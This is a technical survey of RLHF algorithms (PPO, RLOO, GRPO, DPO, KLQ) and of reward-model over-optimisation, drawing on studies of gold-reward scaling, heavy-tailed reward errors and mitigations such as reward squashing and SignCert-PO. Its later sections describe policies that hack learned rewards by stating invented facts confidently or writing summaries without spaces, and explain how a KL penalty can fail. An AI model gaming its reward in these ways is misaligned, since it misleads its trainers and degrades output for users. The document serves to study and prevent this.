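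Unequal tuning of the learning rate is a less likely cause. Ahmadian and colleagues tried three rates for RLOO and two for PPO, but all the algorithms ended up using $10^{-6}$, the lowest rate tried for either.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes it possible to compare this PPO with someone else's. DPO removes the reward model, the value model and sampling during training. It uses $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score in the pairwise loss and trains the policy directly on the recorded comparisons:

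$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

In Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama experiment, DPO won 61.9% of comparisons with the labellers' preferred responses and PPO won 32.0%. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* reports the same kind of comparison on HH-RLHF for Llama 2 7B, also with GPT-4 as judge. DPO won 55% and PPO 57%, with 21% ties for each. The base models and judging instructions differ, but DPO's win rates in the two studies were only 7 points apart while PPO's were 25 points apart, so a much better PPO was evidently possible on this task.

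### What a tuned PPO contains

The same paper added three changes to PPO one after another. The dialogue policy was trained on a learned reward, and its responses were scored by a separate reward model not used in training. For the two programming tasks, the reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise.

| Version | HH-RLHF, evaluation score | APPS, introductory, solved within 5 tries | CodeContest, solved within 1,000 tries |
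|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Plain PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| + moving-average reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

The moving reference is meant to stop the KL penalty from holding the policy close to the SFT model on hard tasks.

On the dialogues, plain PPO already achieved 94% of the total gain. The larger batch added nothing and the moving reference added 0.002. On the programming tasks, the three changes turned a policy that was worse than the SFT model into one that was clearly better. This fits the claim that controlling noise matters less in preference training, but it also shows that starting from a fine-tuned model isn't enough, since the programming policies did too. The source of the reward may not explain the contrast, because the models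 also differed in size, with 7 billion parameters for dialogue and 34 billion for programming.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang et al., 2024) compared PPO with DPO on five preference datasets, starting from TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter chat model. All the rewards were learned, but in some datasets language models made the comparisons instead of people. Averaged over 11 benchmarks grouped by skill, PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher on coding and 2.5 points lower on truthfulness. On the two datasets of human comparisons, PPO led overall by 0.1 and 1.2 points.

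The PPO used by Ivison and colleagues already lacked many of the usual details. It did not normalise or whiten rewards, and it kept $\beta$ fixed. It did start the value model as a copy of the reward model, whiten the advantages, set $\lambda$ to 0.95 and give truncated responses a large negative reward, such as −10. It took only one gradient step per batch of 64, so the ratio and value clips in the code could never act. Ivison and colleagues found that repeated passes over a batch made training unstable.

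Ivison and colleagues ran no version without a value model, so their results don't show that the value model helped. It did cause problems when they tried to save time by sampling 512 responses at once and training on them in minibatches of 64. Training became severely unstable because the value model didn't learn fast enough to supply reliable advantages. Recomputing the token probabilities and value predictions before each minibatch fixed this and cut training from 60 hours to 12, but the benchmark average fell from 61.7 to 61.1.

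This is consistent with the programming results, where larger batches helped, because Ivison and colleagues kept the minibatch at 64. Their larger batch therefore made the samples staler without making each gradient less noisy. When they sampled four responses per prompt and used them all in a larger update, the average recovered to 61.4.

Better reward models changed the general results very little. Four reward models, each with 13 or 70 billion parameters and trained on one of two datasets, scored between 61.0 and 79.8 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model ranks two responses correctly. The policies trained with them averaged between 61.6 and 62.8, and the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. The best policy used a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and most of its gain came from grade-school maths, where accuracy rose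 from 53% to 58%.

The choice of benchmarks explains some of this. Preference training barely changed factual knowledge, for instance, so an average that includes factual benchmarks understates the effect on chat quality. But a chat benchmark scored by a model has its own bias. When Ivison and colleagues lowered the KL coefficient, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose while maths accuracy fell. GPT-4 both supplied the preferences behind the reward models and judged AlpacaEval 2.

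Improving the reward model on the policy's own outputs may help more than improving it in general. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports higher win rates than ordinary PPO on chat and summarisation after correcting the reward model for the policy's drift.

DPO's results also suggest that the KL penalty is one of the harder parts of PPO to remove. Suppose the reference model gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each and never produces a third, and the only recorded comparison prefers the first to the second. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* shows that any policy that gives the second response zero probability and the first a nonzero probability minimizes DPO's loss. A policy that produces the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% of the time therefore minimizes it, although nobody has judged the third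 response. PPO's KL penalty rules this policy out because the reference model never produces the third response.

### Dropping the clip but keeping the value model

KL-regularised Q-learning (KLQ), the algorithm of Brown and colleagues, removes the clip and the policy-gradient loss but keeps the value model and $\lambda$. It defines the value of choosing token $y_t$ as

$$Q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+V_t$$

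and fits $Q_t$ by squared error to a target built from later rewards and predictions. Because $Q_t$ contains the policy's own probability, fitting it also trains the policy.

The target equals the old $Q_t$ plus the GAE advantage. On the first gradient step, the error is therefore PPO's advantage, and KLQ pushes the policy in the same direction as PPO. On later steps, the error shrinks as $Q_t$ approaches its target, but this shrinking restrains the policy much less than a clip does. With $\beta=0.05$ and an advantage of 0.44, a 20% rise in the token's probability closes only 2% of the gap between $Q_t$ and its target, whereas the clip would already have stopped PPO from pushing the probability higher.

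KLQ still matched PPO on the learned reward with four passes over each batch, twice as many gradient steps as Ahmadian and colleagues took. KLQ used settings originally chosen for PPO, so extra tuning can't explain the result.

Brown and colleagues disagree with Ahmadian and colleagues about $\lambda$. Early tests by Brown's group suggested that relying on later value predictions helps, at least for KLQ with one response per prompt. If both findings hold, the best $\lambda$ depends on how well the value model has been trained.

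### Baselines without a value model

More recent work mostly compares algorithms that have already dropped the value model. RLOO and GRPO differ less than their descriptions suggest, because

$$R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j=\frac{k}{k-1}\,(R_i-\bar R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average over the whole group. RLOO's advantage is therefore the one Dr. GRPO uses, multiplied by a constant (1.14 for eight responses), and Adam largely cancels constants. The remaining differences lie in GRPO's division by the standard deviation, its clip and the place of the KL penalty. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, accordingly describes the practical difference as modest at reasonable group sizes. On a task with checkable answers, finding the right element on a computer screen, *Grounding Computer Use Agents on Human Demonstrations* (2025) reports averages of 65.7% for RLOO and 65.3% for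 GRPO.

RLOO did much better than GRPO in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), where AI-generated feedback supplied the reward for an agent that searches the web. The evaluation used that same reward. RLOO also produced longer outputs and read more web pages, which the paper suggests may explain its higher reward. Dr. GRPO gave no clear gain over GRPO there, so the leave-one-out baseline is unlikely to explain the difference. RLOO's use of fresh samples is a more likely cause.

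*REINFORCE++* (2025) normalises advantages over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. It shows that its version with a baseline is equivalent to PPO with $\lambda=1$ and batch statistics in place of the value model's predictions. In a large batch, such as 1,024 responses, the mean and standard deviation are nearly constant, so normalisation adds little bias.

This reasoning applies to any reward, but a learned reward's zero point can differ between prompts, which adds noise if the batch mean is the only baseline. If every response to one post scores between −2 and −1 while the batch averages 0, all of them get negative advantages, including the best. The effect averages out over many samples, but a group baseline or an accurate value model would remove the noise. The running average in Ahmadian and colleagues' REINFORCE has the same weakness, which may partly explain why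 RLOO did better.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) examines techniques of this kind on reasoning tasks such as maths, where a program can check the answer. The effects of most of them depended on the model, data, reward mechanism and other settings, so how algorithms rank on checkable maths problems is a poor guide to how they will rank in preference training.

### What this means for value-model tricks

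Removing the value model removes the choice of its starting weights, its pre-training stage, the value clip and $\lambda$. In RLOO and GRPO, the zero point of a learned reward also cancels immediately. The fixed score for an unfinished response still has to be chosen carefully, because it is averaged with the reward model's scores.

RLOO keeps one fewer large network in memory than PPO but needs several responses per prompt. Generation took more than 95% of training time in Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs, so the extra responses can slow training considerably.

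Ahmadian and colleagues' results show that a value model is optional when responses are short and the reward is learned. Projects that keep one can start with $\lambda=1$ and lower it only after checking that the value predictions are accurate and that responses aren't getting shorter. Long reasoning with a checked answer is different, because VAPO and BPCO both trained well with a value model once its starting weights, targets or range were corrected.

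## How the tricks interact with exploitation of the reward model

Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare responses and found that the simpler algorithms gave better ones. In most experiments on single tricks, researchers used no outside judge and counted a trick as helpful if the reward rose faster or further. With a learned reward, a trick can pass that test just by making *over-optimisation* start sooner. This is the stage of training when the proxy reward (the score PPO trains on) keeps rising while quality by an outside measure falls.

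### Two failures that raised the reward

In Zheng and colleagues' plain PPO run, the reward rose without a matching gain in judged quality. The training losses did not reveal the problem, because they converged smoothly while the policy settled into a few fixed patterns. Its responses were longer, its KL divergence from the SFT model was higher, and its perplexity was lower, meaning that it had become very sure of each next token.

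Some of the reward models' errors were visible before PPO began. Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs on which the reward models disagreed most with the labellers. In the Chinese pairs, the reward model preferred much longer responses that made up facts. In the English pairs, it gave low scores to honest answers that admitted to lacking information. When one user asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi dish, the labellers preferred a reply that asked for more details, but the reward model preferred one that confidently and wrongly called it a porridge. Training with PPO on these scores makes the policy more likely to state invented facts with confidence.

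A reward model's test accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will work in PPO. Zheng and colleagues found that their reward models were about as accurate after 200 training steps, roughly a fifth of an epoch, as after a full epoch, but PPO performed poorly when they initialized it from the 200-step version.

The two over-optimised 1-billion-parameter runs in the 2024 replication are a more extreme case. GPT-3.5 rarely preferred their summaries to the reference summaries. When Huang and colleagues read them, they found sentences written without spaces, such as one that began "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". A summary has at most 53 tokens, so the KL of 85 in one of these runs is at least 1.6 nats per token. The typical token was therefore about five times as likely under the policy as under the reference model.

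The penalised reward was still higher than in the other runs, because the reward model's score had risen by more than the penalty for drift. Huang and colleagues remark that nothing was wrong with the optimisation in these runs. In a fixed-reward experiment they would have counted as the best runs at their size, and a trick that sped them up would have led to summaries without spaces sooner.

### Measuring the fall with a gold reward

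Paying people to judge a policy at every stage of training is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always choosing the one it scored higher. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest.

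They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs, or best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They tracked the gold reward but did not optimise against it.

The gold reward rose and then fell under both methods. Let $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$ be the policy's distance from its starting point. With fitted constants $a$ and $b$ that differ between the methods, the gain in gold reward followed

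$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d).$$

The PPO curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d^*=e^{a/b-1}$, and the gain there is $b\,d^*$. At any distance $d$, the share of the maximum gain is $u(1-\log u)$ with $u=d/d^*$, whatever the values of $a$ and $b$.

| KL compared with its value at the peak | 1/10 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
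| Share of the maximum gold gain | 68% | 85% | 100% | 92% | 61% | 0% |

Going by this curve, stopping too early is cheap. A policy at a quarter of the best KL already has 85% of the possible gain, while one at four times the best KL has lost more than a third of it. (The fitted form probably fails very close to the start, where its slope would be infinite.)

Larger proxies made $b$ smaller, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but it peaked at almost the same KL.

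Dropping PPO and all its implementation details doesn't remove over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to DPO-family methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction to those methods did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty in one set of runs. At a given KL, a penalised policy had a higher proxy reward than an unpenalised one but no higher gold reward. An experimenter who had only the proxy would have concluded that the penalty gave more reward for the same KL. In fact, the penalty only made the run settle at an earlier point on the same curve of gold reward against KL, much as stopping it early would have done.

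Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. The result is compatible with Zheng and colleagues' view that the penalty is critical for stability, because a penalised policy drifts less in a given number of steps. A researcher who can't measure quality during training may need the penalty even if stopping at the right time would work as well.

### Faster training on the same curve

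Many of the tricks in PPO code, such as better initialisation of the value model or a better choice of $\lambda$, make optimisation more efficient. If they don't change the curve, they only affect how soon the policy reaches each point on it.

In the PPO runs without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A trick that lets PPO make the same progress in half the steps would therefore give the policy four times the KL after the same number of steps. If the old run ended at a quarter of the KL at which gold reward peaks, the trick raises the gain in gold reward from 85% to 100% of its maximum. If the old run ended at the peak, the trick lowers the gain to 61%. The proxy reward rises in both cases, so an ablation scored by the proxy would show the trick as an improvement even when it lowers gold reward.

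An outside judge can also mislead if it scores only the last checkpoint of each run, because the result depends on when the researchers stopped training. A fairer comparison is to have the judge score several checkpoints from each run and compare the best from each. Researchers can also compare two versions of the same algorithm at equal KL. This doesn't work for very different algorithms, because some drift has no effect on the reward. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for the same change in reward, but reached a higher peak gold score.

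The number of comparisons limits how far any of these methods can go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model the gold rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. A share $p$ of all responses suits any given prompt. With $M$ comparisons and a KL of at most $K$, the expected gain of any policy is then at most

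$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves only slowly as the number of draws grows. With $p=1$, 5,000 comparisons support a KL of 9.2 nats, and the 92,858 in the 2024 replication support 12.1. Nearly nineteen times as much data raises the upper bound on the gain by only 15%. The bound applies however the reward model and the policy learn from the comparisons, so under these assumptions no PPO trick can produce a larger gain.

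Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. They used best-of-$n$ and direct reweighting of responses instead of PPO. PPO uses KL less efficiently than these methods, so 12 nats shouldn't be read as a limit for a PPO run.

### Why a KL penalty can fail

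Ordinary random error in the reward model can't explain why the gold reward falls. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. If the gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors 0.5, then each extra point of proxy reward brings, on average,

$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.5^2}=0.8$$

points of gold reward. The policy gains less than the proxy suggests, but it always gains. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed fall that the errors must have another distribution or another cause.

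One candidate is a heavy-tailed error distribution, in which huge errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Kwa and colleagues argue in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can then fail completely. A very simple policy is enough to see why. With probability $p$ it writes a response that the reward model overrates by more than $t$ points, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the reference model. If the reference model writes such overrated responses with probability $q$, the policy's KL is at most $p\log(1/q)$. When errors average zero under the reference model, the policy's gain from error, after the penalty, is at least

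$$p\,\Big(t-\beta\log\frac1q\Big).$$

Whether the penalty eventually exceeds the reward depends on how fast $\log(1/q)$ grows with $t$. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, $\log(1/q)$ is about $t^2/2$, so the penalty exceeds the reward for large enough $t$. For a heavy tail such as $q=t^{-3}$, $\log(1/q)$ is only $3\log t$, so the reward minus the penalty grows without limit at any $\beta$.

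With $t=100$ and $p=0.1$, the policy gains at least 10 points. Under the bell curve, this requires a KL of about 500 nats, so the penalty at $\beta=0.05$ is 25 points, which outweighs the gain. Under the heavy tail, the KL is at most 1.4 nats, so the penalty is at most 0.07 points. Even at $\beta=1$, the penalty is at most 1.4 points, still well below the gain.

If the errors are independent of true quality, the overrated responses are of average quality, so the policy earns a very high score while its true quality doesn't change. Heavy-tailed errors alone would therefore not make the policy worse than the starting model. For that to happen, the policy has to find overrated responses that are also bad, such as summaries without spaces.

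The argument also shows only that such policies exist, and PPO has to find them by sampling. In the example, the reference model produces one of these responses in a million attempts, and a whole run in the 2024 replication sampled a million responses, so PPO might sample the exploit once or never. It can much more easily reach an exploit through small changes that each raise the score a little. A real reward model's scores are also finite for responses of limited length, so what matters in practice is how heavy the tail is over the scores PPO can reach. The long tail of scores that Zheng and colleagues saw doesn't show how heavy that tail is, because it came from the trained policy and combined the reward model's errors with any true improvement.

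### Limiting what one response can earn

Bounding the score blocks the heavy-tail exploit whatever the shape of the tail. If the code clips scores to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, no error can gain a response more than $2\delta$. A smoother alternative is to pass the score through the logistic function after subtracting the score of a fixed reference response $y_0$ to the same prompt:

$$\tilde r(x,y)=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0)\big).$$

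Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the probability that a labeller would prefer the response to the reference. Its logarithm is bounded above but still penalises very low scores heavily.

| Lead over the reference response, in points | −4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squashed reward | 0.018 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.881 | 0.982 | 1.000 |
| Logarithm of squashed reward | −4.018 | −0.693 | −0.313 | −0.127 | −0.018 | 0.000 |

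The first point of lead over the reference adds 0.231 to the squashed reward, while the ten points between 4 and 14 add only 0.018. Once the policy is well ahead, a higher score adds too little reward to offset the KL penalty for drifting further, so the policy stops drifting. With a fixed reward, this flattening would only waste information and slow learning, but with a learned reward, a lead of 14 points is more likely to be an error than a real difference of that size, because labellers can hardly express a preference stronger than always choosing one response.

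Squashing makes the zero point and scale of the scores matter again, since they determine where the curve flattens, and it gives the policy little extra reward for responses that really are outstanding. It also doesn't correct moderate errors in the same direction. For example, the reward models that Singhal and colleagues studied gave longer answers higher scores throughout the ordinary range, so a policy could still increase its reward by writing more.

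Dividing by a group's standard deviation can undo the protection that squashing the rewards provides. Suppose GRPO compares two responses with leads of 4 and 14. Their squashed rewards differ by only 0.018, but after the division their advantages are −1 and 1, the same as for leads of −4 and 4. Batch-level whitening has a similar effect once nearly every response in the batch is on the flat part of the squashing curve. A program that squashes its scores should therefore omit the division or use a fixed scaling factor instead.

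Weng and colleagues combined a bounded reward with a fixed factor. They kept each part of the reward between 0 and 1 so that the judge's overall score wouldn't dominate the scores from the checklist and the checking programs. They also steadily reduced the weight of the overall score during training, so raising it adds less to the policy's reward later on. They didn't test the bound on its own, and Zheng and colleagues didn't measure how clipping alone affected judged quality in their clipping experiments.

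Normalisation affects exploitation because it sets the effective strength of the KL penalty. If scores under the reference model followed a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the policy with the best penalised reward would have a KL of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$, so doubling the spread of the scores would quadruple this KL. For normalised scores ($s=1$) and $\beta=0.05$, the KL would be 200 nats and the average score would be 20 standard deviations above the start. Real scores level off long before that, but the calculation suggests that at this $\beta$ a run often reaches its step limit well before the penalty balances the reward.

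When a few responses begin to earn extreme scores, scaling by running statistics shrinks every score relative to the KL penalty, which unintentionally slows the policy. With a fixed reward this would look like a flaw, since the policy slows just as it finds high-reward responses. With a reward model the slowdown may help, because sudden extreme scores may be the first sign of an exploit.

### Discounting advantages with an unreliable sign

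Bounds limit very high scores, but small errors in the reward model can also do harm by giving an advantage the wrong sign. Dividing by a small standard deviation amplifies these errors. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) proposes SignCert-PO, a method that reduces their effect.

The method estimates how much the reward model would have to change before a response's advantage changed sign. A reward model turns its internal features $h$ for a response into a score through a final linear layer with weights $w$. Let $A_j$ be the Dr. GRPO advantage of response $j$, $h_j$ its features and $\bar h$ the average features of its group. The smallest change in $w$ that can flip the sign has length

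$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}.$$

SignCert-PO then assumes that the weights could be wrong by any change of length up to $\varepsilon$ and gives each response the least favourable advantage within that range:

$$\tilde A_j=\Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_j}\Big)A_j.$$

Suppose four responses have advantages of 2.0, 0.3, −0.4 and −1.9, and each response's features are at a distance of 10 from the average. With $\varepsilon=0.035$, every advantage moves 0.35 towards zero, giving 1.65, −0.05, −0.05 and −1.55. The second advantage changes sign, so the update now makes that response slightly less likely. The code sets $\varepsilon$ in each batch so that a chosen share of the advantages, between 10% and 50% in the experiments, changes sign.

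Ono and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries and on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They used a gold model to label the training pairs and later to compare the policies' responses with reference responses. They compared SignCert-PO with Dr. GRPO and with three other methods for limiting over-optimisation. UWO averages several reward models and subtracts a penalty for their disagreement, BSPO discourages responses unlike the reward model's training data, and AdvPO subtracts an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty. Win rates are percentages. Figures without a spread come from a single seed, except in the SFT column, which omits the spread.

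| Task and policy | SFT model | Dr. GRPO | Best of the other three | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 ± 5.4 | 47.0 ± 2.6 (AdvPO) | 60.0 ± 2.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 ± 3.1 | 78.3 ± 0.7 (BSPO) | 66.0 ± 1.9 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 ± 6.5 | 69.1 (AdvPO) | 72.0 ± 4.2 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 ± 2.3 | 90.0 (AdvPO) | 91.2 ± 0.8 |
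| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 ± 5.1 | 38.3 (UWO) | 48.6 ± 2.1 |
| AlpacaFarm, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 ± 4.0 | 48.6 ± 0.9 (AdvPO) | 50.8 ± 3.4 |

On AlpacaFarm, ordinary training left both policies worse than the SFT model they started from. SignCert-PO helped most where Dr. GRPO did badly, but it made little difference on summaries with the Qwen models.

The 39-point gain in the first row mostly reflects when the runs ended. The Dr. GRPO policy reached a win rate of 55.8% before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and ended at 60.0%. At their peaks, the two methods are about 6 points apart. A researcher with a reliable judge could have recovered most of the difference by keeping an earlier Dr. GRPO checkpoint, although the remaining 6 points suggest that SignCert-PO changes the curve that the win rate follows during training as well as how fast the policy moves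 along it.

Most of the effect seems to come from reducing small advantages. Ono and colleagues grouped responses by weight and found that the size of the advantage varied strongly between groups, while the distance from the average features hardly did. A version that used only the size of the advantage reached 54.3%. The method may therefore give little protection against a response whose score is far too high, since a large advantage keeps most of its weight. Bounding the score deals with that case, so the two approaches could complement each other.

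SignCert-PO doesn't replace the KL penalty, since the gold reward collapsed at $\beta=0.001$ with or without SignCert-PO. With about twenty times as many preference pairs, every SignCert-PO setting did worse than Dr. GRPO on Pythia 1B. The best setting reached 56.1%, compared with 64.1% for Dr. GRPO, in single runs. Ono and colleagues attribute the general decline at that data size to an overfitted reward model.

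Ono and colleagues derive an approximate version for PPO's token-level advantages but report results only for Dr. GRPO, so their experiments also don't show how well the idea works in PPO. They chose every method's settings by the gold win rate on the evaluation prompts, which isn't possible without a gold model.

### How far to trust a gold reward

A gold reward is also a model, and it can be wrong in the same ways as the proxy. All the reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture. If the gold model and the proxy share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores and counts as an improvement, so the measured over-optimisation would be too small.

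The gold model's scores may also be unreliable for text unlike its training data. Late in a run, the policy may write strings of repeated words or sentences without spaces, and the exact gold score is then a poor measure of quality. Readers can recognize the clearest failures without a score, but unreliable scores could distort the shape of the curve at high KL, and so affect claims about how quickly quality falls.

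Treating a gold model as the truth also leaves out the labellers' own mistakes. A gold model trained on the choices of the 2019 labellers would probably score copying whole sentences highly. Gold experiments measure how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but not how far labellers' choices depart from what people want, which also matters in a real project. Gao and colleagues also made the labels cleaner than real ones by always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred.

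Ono and colleagues partly answer these objections by having other models judge the same Pythia 1B policies. SignCert-PO's win rate was 60.0% with the original gold model, 78.5% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 43.7% with Gemma 3 27B, an independent model. Dr. GRPO's win rates were 21.0%, 28.6% and 13.3%, respectively. The methods ranked in the same order with each judge, but the win rates differ too much to be compared across judges. No people judged these policies, so an error common to all three judges would remain hidden.

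### Warning signs during training

Each of these signals changed in at least one failed run, and most can change in a healthy one too.

| Signal | In the failed runs | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training losses | Converged smoothly | They measure how well training fits the proxy |
| KL from the SFT model | About 50 and 85 in the replication | The best gold reward can occur at a higher KL |
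| Response length | Rose | Better responses may need more words |
| Perplexity | Fell | It shows how sure the policy is, which need not reflect quality |
| Distribution of scores | Grew a long upper tail | A few responses may really be much better |
| Reward model's agreement with an outside judge | Fell towards 50% | It needs fresh judgements and a reliable judge |

The KL at which further training starts to exploit the reward model varies between setups. In the Pythia 1B runs by Ono and colleagues, the gold reward under Dr. GRPO peaked at a KL of about 100, which is higher than the KL in either failed run of the replication. Both projects used models of the same size to summarise Reddit posts in at most 53 tokens, but their reward models and sampling temperatures differed. A team has to find the useful KL range for its own setup, and again after changing the reward model.

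Length and perplexity are most useful when their trends change suddenly. Zheng and colleagues found that both moved in much the same way early in training under every PPO variant they tried, including those that later stayed stable. They suggest this shared movement may reflect a bias in the reward model.

Checking the reward model on the policy's own responses is more direct. Ono and colleagues compared its rankings with the gold model's as the policy drifted. Agreement fell towards 50%, the level of random guessing, under Dr. GRPO but stayed near 60% under SignCert-PO. Smaller reward models lost accuracy faster. High agreement doesn't guarantee good responses. In the runs with twenty times the data, SignCert-PO raised agreement to 69% at one setting, but its win rate was only 43%, compared with 64% for Dr. GRPO.

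A project without a gold model can have people, or a judge model unrelated to the reward model, compare a few hundred pairs of recent responses. With 400 pairs, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points, small enough to tell 60% agreement from 50%. Reading some of the responses takes even less work, and Huang and colleagues discovered the missing spaces this way. Saving checkpoints regularly makes these checks more useful, because a team that notices the decline late can still return to an earlier policy.
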